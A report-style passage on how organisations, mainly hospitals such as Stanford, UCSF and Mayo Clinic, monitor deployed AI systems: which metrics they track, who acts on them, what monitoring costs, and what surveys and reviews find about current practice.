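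| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Performance, harmful effects and changes, with no named metrics | Periodic, where feasible |
| US bank guidance | Nobody, as it is not enforceable | Outputs compared with real outcomes | Independent experts challenge the model |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.1 | Organisations that adopt the standard | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |

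Regulators have a good reason to be this vague. The council's three uses of one language model needed three different sets of variables, so a single list prescribed for every high-risk system would be wrong for most of them. However, regulators could require organisations to explain more of their reasoning without choosing the metrics for them. For instance, every plan could have to state which failure each variable would reveal, and how the organisation would find faults that no automated check had flagged.

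### How Stanford turns a metric into an action

Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, has specified many of these missing details. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework, which centers on what the hospital should do when a system fails. Each plan states which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. The refund assistant's plan has nearly the same parts.

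The framework divides monitoring into three areas. System integrity covers whether the software runs and whether changes to other hospital systems have disrupted it. Performance covers whether the software's outputs stay accurate as medical care and patients' data change. Impact covers whether the software still benefits clinicians and patients. Faults in different areas usually need different people to fix them.

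One of Stanford's predictive models, in use since May 2025, identifies patients who may have peripheral artery disease without knowing it (Tsering, 2025, *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*). The disease narrows the arteries in the legs and can lead to amputation. The model uses diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions. Staff ask the patients it identifies about symptoms. If a patient has symptoms, the system notifies their primary care doctor, who can refer them to a specialist clinic. The clinic compares blood pressure in the arms and legs to confirm or rule out the disease.

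Tsering mentions a monitoring plan that covers all three areas but doesn't give its metrics. The entries below are invented to show how the framework could apply.

| Area | Metric | When | Person | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of eligible patients who get a score | Daily | Data engineer | Find and repair the missing data |
| Performance | Share of tested patients who have the disease | Every three months | Data scientist | Change the threshold or retrain the model |
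| Impact | Number of newly diagnosed patients who start treatment | Every three months | Head of primary care | Repair the referral process or retire the model |

Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients in three months. Of these, 300 report symptoms, doctors refer 200, the clinic tests 150, and 60 have the disease. In the next three months, the model again flags 1,000 patients and 300 report symptoms, but busy doctors refer only 100. The clinic tests 75 and finds 30 with the disease. The model's performance hasn't changed, since 40% of tested patients had the disease both times, but its impact has halved. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because the drop came from fewer referrals.

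Neither metric measures how many patients the model overlooks, because patients without a flag don't get tested. The test is non-invasive, so Stanford could get a rough estimate by offering it to a random sample of them. If there were 20,000 unflagged patients and 3 of a random 300 had the disease, the best estimate would be 200 overlooked patients, with a plausible range from about 40 to 580.

### Fixed tasks in ChatEHR

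Stanford's main generative system is ChatEHR, which gives language models access to a patient's entire medical record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its two forms: seven "automations" that apply fixed instructions to many records, for example to find patients who may qualify for hospice care, and a chat window in which clinicians can ask anything about a patient. The system had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to the Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

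In Stanford's pilots, how often AI summaries were usable depended heavily on the task. In one clinic, two thirds of the summaries of patients' histories before their visits were usable. When nurses tried a similar system for end-of-shift summaries, only one in eight was usable. The pilots were small, with 29 patients in the first and six nurses judging the second, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

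Automations are the easier form to monitor because their task is known in advance. For each new automation, clinicians create a test by labeling a set of real cases with the correct answers. The team reruns the test whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying language model. It also periodically retrieves some of the same patients' records again to check whether they still match the original copies.

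This second check should reveal a broken connection to the records. At Mayo Clinic, a new laboratory code hid recent troponin tests from the model. The check might miss a fault like that because a patient's older results could come back unchanged, so the test set also needs some new cases.

When an automation is in daily use, Stanford asks clinicians whether they agree with its output, then tracks what happens to the patient. The results show why a single threshold can't work for every purpose.

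| Automation | Flags that reviewers agree with | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient hospice | 81% | 20% of confirmed patients get a referral to inpatient hospice |
| Shared care for surgical patients | 77.9% | The service sees 50% of confirmed patients |
| Infections after surgery | Target of 10% | Staff review 40% fewer charts |

The goal for the surgical infection automation is a 10% agreement rate, which would be very poor for the hospice automation. Stanford designed the surgical automation to catch nearly every infection, and a trained reviewer checks each flag, so nine false alarms for each real case are acceptable.

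In the hospice figures, clinicians agree with most flags, but only a fifth of the patients they confirm get a referral. One reason may be that clinicians can agree with a flag if the patient may become suitable for hospice later. Patients may also refuse hospice or be too ill to move. The agreement rate alone therefore overstates how useful the automation is.

Some cells in Stanford's monitoring table are empty. A few automations have no performance metric because the team introduced them before it began consistently collecting clinicians' feedback. For others, nobody can easily observe what happens after the output, so the team relies mostly on users' comments.

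Clinicians' feedback on flagged patients can't reveal which patients an automation missed. The labelled test set can reveal some misses, but it may not resemble current patients. Stanford keeps its test sets up to date by adding clinicians' verdicts. If most of these verdicts concern flagged patients, though, the sets will gradually fill with cases the automation already finds.

A random audit would take little time by comparison. According to the Shah Lab, the hospice automation screens 600 charts a day and saves 18 to 20 hours of work, so a manual check takes about two minutes per chart. Reviewing 100 random unflagged charts a month would take a little over three hours, while the automation saves around 550. If the reviewers found no eligible patients, Stanford could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of unflagged patients were eligible. With 560 or more unflagged charts a day, the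 automation could still be missing up to about 17 patients daily, so it would be worth pooling several months of audits.

### Why benchmarks weren't enough for the chat window

The chat window is harder to monitor because nobody knows what clinicians will ask. Before release, Stanford chose its language models partly with MedHELM, a collection of 37 benchmarks built around a list of 121 medical tasks. After release, the team used software to group users' questions and found 849 kinds of medical task. Only 10 of the 20 most common kinds matched a task on MedHELM's list.

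A good benchmark score therefore did not directly measure performance on half of the most common tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that no set of benchmarks can anticipate every use of such a system, and that matching benchmarks to real tasks has to continue after release. However, the software sorts questions by medical task only approximately. Two clinicians who checked 100 questions agreed with its choice of task 73.5% of the time on average.

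Summaries were the most common request, at about 30% of the total, so Stanford built a separate check for them. Software cuts each summary into short passages and finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether the record supports every fact. The check counts a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the retrieved passages supports it and as an inaccuracy if they contradict it.

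| | Pilot, July 2025 | After release, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one error | 44% | 50% |

The small improvement could be due to chance, or to the change from 150 pilot users to more than 1,000 regular ones. The absolute numbers are more worrying, since half of the summaries after release had at least two unsupported statements. Most of the pilot errors that people read mixed up the order of events, numbers, or who had done what. Some were more serious, such as describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

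This check may label a true statement a hallucination if the search fails to find the passage that supports it. More importantly, the judge checks only what a summary includes, so a summary that left out a penicillin allergy could get a perfect score even though the omission might kill the patient. The average also gives a wrong author the same weight as a wrong dose. Stanford does instruct the judge to rate the possible harm on a five-point scale, from none to death. The share of summaries in the top two levels would be worth tracking separately, with its own threshold.

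Users' ratings alone would have made the system look better. About 5% of users left feedback, and two thirds of it was positive. For summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% of ratings were positive, although the judge found an average of 2.3 errors per summary across all the summaries it checked. Clinicians may not have noticed the errors, or may have thought them minor. The ratings also varied with the wording of the request. Among requests for a patient's history, 77.3% of ratings were positive when the clinician asked a question and 67.3% when the clinician asked for a summary. A change in how people phrase requests could therefore change the score even if the system stayed the same.

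Shah and colleagues note that clinicians may check less as they get used to the tool. They plan to add citations that link each fact to its place in the record, and they recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. A drop in this rate would be ambiguous, like the override rate, but if the judge was still finding as many errors as before, Stanford would have a clear reason to intervene.

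Duke University's health system has a similar tool, Scout, which already provides such citations. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examines who used Scout, for what, and how much computing it needed, but does not re-evaluate its accuracy or look at patients' outcomes. High adoption isn't evidence of a low error rate, and it makes knowing that rate more important.

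### How UCSF chose its measures

Stanford's documents describe what the hospital measures but say less about how a group of people with different priorities should agree on a list. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) developed a process for this when it introduced an AI scribe, software that drafts a medical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* sets out the steps:

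1. Staff searched published studies for measures that other researchers had used, and sorted them under topics such as safety, fairness and effects on work.
2. A panel of AI officers, data scientists, clinicians and researchers rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. Panel members could add measures of their own.
3. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility went forward.
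4. Smaller groups worked out which notes to sample, where the data would come from, and how to analyse them.
5. The full panel met again to settle the final list.

The panel used a modified Delphi method, in which experts work towards agreement through structured rounds of rating and discussion. Rating importance separately from feasibility helps prevent a panel from choosing a metric just because the data already exist. For example, average note length might score 9 for feasibility, but it would still be rejected if the panel gave it 3 for importance.

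However, the feasibility cut-off can exclude important measures. Suppose the panel gives "share of notes that leave out a symptom the patient mentioned" 9 for importance but 4 for feasibility, because someone would have to compare notes with recordings. The measure would be dropped, even though omissions are among the faults that both people and AI judges find hardest to notice. The cut-off is understandable, because UCSF wanted an initial set it could use quickly. A hospital that copies the process could keep a list of measures that were important but too difficult, and review it each year. Some may become feasible with a small sample, such as 50 notes every three months.

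The way a panel combines its ratings can also decide the result. If five people rate a measure's importance as 9, 9, 9, 3 and 3, the median is 9 but the mean is 6.6. With a cutoff between the two, the measure would pass only if the panel used the median, so the panel should choose the rule before it votes. It should also ask why two members disagree so strongly, since they may know something about the measure that the others don't.

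UCSF does not list patients among the panel's members. A patient might care about things that clinicians overlook, such as whether the note records their own account of a symptom or the scribe's tidier version. UCSF shares the final measures on request instead of publishing them online, which makes it harder for other hospitals to compare their choices with UCSF's. The process also does not test the measures it selects. A panel can unanimously choose a poor proxy, so the hospital still has to check each measure against the quantity it is meant to represent.

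### What the plans automate and what they cost

The published plans divide the work in broadly similar ways. Software collects the numbers, while people define what counts as a fault and decide what to do about it. The table adds Mayo Clinic's Control Tower for comparison.

| Plan | Work for software | Work for people | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's automations | Record errors and delays, and rerun tests when a model changes | Label test cases, agree or disagree with outputs, and follow up on patients | No separate figure for monitoring |
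| Stanford's chat window | Sort questions by task and check summaries in a 10% sample of conversations | Rate answers, check the sorting, and examine errors | No separate figure for monitoring; the language models that answer clinicians cost about $1,500 a month |
| UCSF's planned platform | Report continuously on AI tools and warn of danger or unfairness | Choose and define the measures | A $5 million gift to build it |
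| Mayo Clinic's Control Tower | Compare recent inputs and predictions with earlier ones | Look at the dashboard twice a week | 10 to 20 minutes a week if nothing is wrong |

The UCSF figure, from Healthcare IT News' *UCSF to build novel continuous AI monitoring platform*, is for a platform that covers many AI tools, so it isn't comparable with the others. Mayo's routine was cheap partly because nobody measured accuracy. None of the figures gives the full cost of monitoring one system, which would include the hours experts spend labelling cases and investigating alarms.

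Stanford gives more detail about savings. Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat window saves about $2.2 million worth of clinicians' time a year, assuming 100 people a day each ask three questions and save ten minutes per question. The ten minutes were not measured. If clinicians spent four of those minutes checking the answer, the saving would fall to about $1.3 million. A plan that counts saved time as a benefit should therefore also measure checking time, or it will reward clinicians for not checking.

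Shah and colleagues also caution that the minutes saved often come in fragments too short for other work. One automation saves case managers about four hours of chart review a day, but this doesn't translate directly into four hours of additional work. The hospital's estimate of $6 million in total first-year savings includes some time of this kind, so not all of it is cash.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals with few resources struggle with the cost of monitoring, and that departments often disagree about what success means. IHI suggests that organisations that can't build dashboards should at least monitor at fixed intervals, specify which metrics to report and in what format, and set thresholds that lead to a formal decision about whether to keep using the tool. The council could meet that standard with a spreadsheet, its 400 monthly reviews and a named manager with the authority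 to switch the assistant off.

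## Surveys and reviews of how monitoring is done

Hospitals that publish their monitoring plans are unlikely to be typical, since hospitals without a plan cannot publish one. Surveys, interviews and literature reviews cover more organisations, though participants are probably more interested in monitoring than most.

### Choosing what to monitor

In April and May 2025, NIST held three online workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems. According to Rao and colleagues, 33 people from US federal agencies attended one, 26 outside experts another, and 157 people the largest. NIST staff also read 87 papers, starting with some that NIST experts recommended and then following the references in those.

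Some attendees didn't know where to begin. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked how far a metric should move before someone acts, and what to do after an alarm goes off.

Attendees also asked whether the scope of monitoring should depend on a system's risk or its use, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. A monitoring plan may need to consider both, because risk helps an organisation decide how much effort to put in, while use determines which variables to track. For example, the council's website assistant and its post-sorting model may deserve equal effort but need different variables tracked.

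The workshops are more useful for listing problems than for ranking them, because Rao and colleagues usually don't say how many attendees held a view. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, though they could choose more than one role. The concerns raised there may differ from those of people who run an AI system every day.

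Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources in November 2026 and found that people still choose most metrics, while software does most of the detection and alerting. They recommend tools that would take a description of the system and the effects of its failures, then draft a monitoring plan for staff to correct. This could save the council time, but someone would still have to describe how a wrong answer could harm a tenant.

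The review divides AI systems into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an AI agent takes, the servers, and the application where people use the outputs. Most sources describe monitoring the model, but only eight cover four layers and none covers all five. This makes faults hard to trace, because a bad prediction may start outside the model. At Mayo Clinic, for example, a new laboratory code hid patients' test results, which could have caused bad predictions.

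The figure of zero out of 94 makes the gap look larger than it is, however. Only systems with AI agents have an agent layer, and 44 of the sources don't cover generative AI, so those 44 could cover four layers at most. An organisation can also combine several tools.

More worryingly, only two of the 94 sources monitor concept drift, whereas changes in inputs are among the most commonly monitored properties. Sources that rely on inputs alone would miss a new savings limit, but some of the others could detect it, because scoring outputs against ground truth can also reveal concept drift.

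### Human and automated checks on AI agents

Another open question from the NIST workshops was how to balance automated monitoring with human-validated monitoring. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports what developers of AI agents do in practice, based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or a pilot.

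The paper's best-known result is that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but every survey question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from their answers.

| Method | Respondents out of 31 | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation | 23 | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| AI judge | 16 | 52% | 35% to 68% |
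| Fixed rules | 13 | 42% | 26% to 59% |

These ranges allow only for chance, not for differences between people who answered and people who didn't. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% who reported using human evaluation may not rely mainly on it.

"Human evaluation" here includes both experts who check outputs for correctness and engineers who decide whether to carry out an agent's recommendation, which is approval. The 74% therefore doesn't measure how many teams carry out random audits.

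In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used an AI judge also had people review outputs. The judge gives each output a confidence score, and experts review the outputs with low scores. The team also checks a random sample of those with high scores, because the judge can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. One of the teams cited for this method has an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval.

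This arrangement is sensible, but its value depends on how many of the outputs the judge rates with high confidence are also read by people, which Pan and colleagues don't report. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a month and the judge rates 1,000 of them with low confidence. Experts read all 1,000 and find 200 faults. They also read 2% of the other 9,000, or 180 outputs, and find three faults. The best estimate is that 150 of those 9,000 outputs are faulty, but the plausible range is from about 30 to 430, so the team could be missing twice as many faults as it finds.

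Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring in production and comparisons between versions. A mistake by the insurance agent may become apparent only later, through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

Many teams also limit the damage an agent can do. Six of those interviewed let their agents read data but not change anything. In the survey, 68% of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy said their agent took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

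Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They also looked for agents that had reached real users, so the 86 deployed systems would not include an agent abandoned because nobody could check its outputs. The results may therefore make human evaluation look more workable than it is. Data collection ended in November 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer, so frequent human intervention may have become less common.

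### Who does the monitoring in hospitals

NIST's attendees repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the results. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) describes what happens when a hospital hasn't settled these questions. Several professions help introduce an AI tool, but none takes charge of maintaining it.

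Researchers interviewed 21 people: ten specialists in clinical data systems, five experts in law or ethics, three clinicians and three computer scientists. Nearly all of them knew that AI models can get worse over time, but most described improvised monitoring. A senior official at a large academic hospital said it had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then started with yearly checks. A computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The system wasn't an AI model, but many models depend on data from systems like it.

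Participants gave reasons why each group was poorly suited to monitoring. A machine learning researcher said that making sure a deployment went well was probably not a researcher's role. Hospital IT departments were too busy keeping older systems running. Clinicians were supposed to catch mistakes, but a legal expert compared relying on them to sending a whole soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper. Nurses might each see one bad prediction for an uncommon kind of patient, months apart, and nobody would connect the cases.

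Owens and colleagues argue that this neglect is partly strategic, because it can be harder to hold a hospital liable for harm it never measured. Their interviews show that people knew about the problems and that some went ahead for fear of being "left behind", but not that any hospital avoided monitoring to escape liability. Participants also complained about shortages of money and trained staff, which would produce the same neglect. It would help to know whether hospitals that receive funding for monitoring still fail to do it.

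One participant suggested copying the rules for US hospital laboratories. Each laboratory must appoint a director who is responsible for the quality of testing, and everyone knows who that is even if the director delegates the work.

The problem also occurs outside hospitals. In Naveed and colleagues' review, 30 of the 94 sources mention unclear responsibilities or missing skills, almost as many as the 31 that mention difficulty in tracing a fault to its cause. About two thirds of the problems in the review come from papers and websites that present a monitoring method or tool, whose writers have a reason to emphasise problems that the tool solves. This bias probably matters less for unclear responsibilities, which software can't easily fix.

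All 21 people whom Owens and colleagues interviewed do some academic research, and 19 work in the United States. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from other participants. They found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, but such plans exist. Mayo Clinic's staff had shared the work of monitoring Control Tower for two years, and Stanford published its framework in the same year as the interviews. The lack of such plans may be worse in small hospitals, which the study barely covered. One participant said that nobody knew how well models from a large health system would work at a community clinic in southern Idaho.

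### How many medical devices have a monitoring plan

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites an earlier review for its figure that 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a monitoring plan.

A count of monitoring plans also depends on what manufacturers disclose, which is often very little. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined every AI device that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. For most devices, neither the official summary nor a published paper gave the design or timing of the study behind the clearance. Safety risks were reported for only 6.1% of devices. If manufacturers don't disclose how they tested a device, their not mentioning a monitoring plan is weak evidence that they have none.

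A published plan doesn't guarantee monitoring either, since the manufacturer may not follow it. The 9% figure also covers only medical devices, so it excludes other AI systems such as the council's assistant.

The study of FDA-cleared devices also found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of them, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. This might mean that AI devices are safer, or that their faults are harder to notice because a wrong prediction doesn't leave a broken part.

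### How few methods have been tested in use

In 2024, Andersen and colleagues published a scoping review of monitoring for clinical AI, covering methods for tracking performance and the reasons for choosing them. A scoping review maps the research on a topic, usually without estimating how well anything works. Naveed and colleagues report that Andersen's review found little empirical evidence and little practical guidance for hospitals. Their own review found a similar shortage across many industries.

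Of the 78 sources in the newer review that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine report an evaluation in live production. Another 22 report a test on a public or private dataset, two report a user study, and 45 report no formal evaluation.

Many of the 45 sources without an evaluation cite popularity instead. One company says more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another says it has monitored more than ten billion predictions. Neither figure measures how many faults the products found or missed. Most of the formal evaluations measured technical results such as detection accuracy and speed, and few examined whether monitoring helped staff or improved the organisation's results.

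The shortage is worst for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 come from outside the academic literature and 33 are websites for monitoring tools.

The way Naveed and colleagues chose their sources affects these numbers. They excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so laboratory experiments on research prototypes don't count. They read only the first 200 Google results, left out websites whose terms restrict research or comparisons with competitors, and did not grade the quality of the remaining sources. The figure of 45 counts sources with no published evaluation. Some companies may have tested their tools privately, but customers can't judge unpublished tests.

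### Comparing common practice with the evidence

The table sets practices that people report against the studies and calculations in earlier sections.

| Practice | Evidence that people do it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| People check or approve outputs | 23 of 31 respondents in Pan and colleagues' survey | Physicians missed two thirds of faulty drafts, and programmers fixed 39% of silent faults |
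| AI judges score outputs | 16 of 31 respondents in the same survey | Accuracy varies widely with the task |
| Experts read uncertain outputs and a random sample of confident ones | Interviews with teams that build agents | Sampling theory supports it, but Pan and colleagues report no results |
| Software looks for changes in inputs | Among the most common methods in Naveed and colleagues' review | Inputs changed in two pandemic studies, but only one found a clear loss of performance |
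| Staff occasionally compare accuracy with the original figure | Interviews by Owens and colleagues | A routine check found the decline in Penn's cancer model, after hundreds of missed prompts |

The first row shows the clearest mismatch. Teams have good reason to use human reviewers, since programs can't check many of the tasks they give to agents. But Pan and colleagues give no figures for how many faults these reviewers catch. If a team has never measured this, it can't tell whether a month with few reported faults means that the outputs were good or that tired reviewers missed the faults.

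The third row has the opposite problem. The method is sound, yet none of these surveys and reviews counts how many organisations use it.

Future surveys could learn more by asking each organisation what revealed its last serious fault and how long the fault had been there. The computer scientist's story about the laboratory system includes both details. If most organisations gave similar answers, that would be strong evidence that their monitoring doesn't work, even if they all had dashboards.
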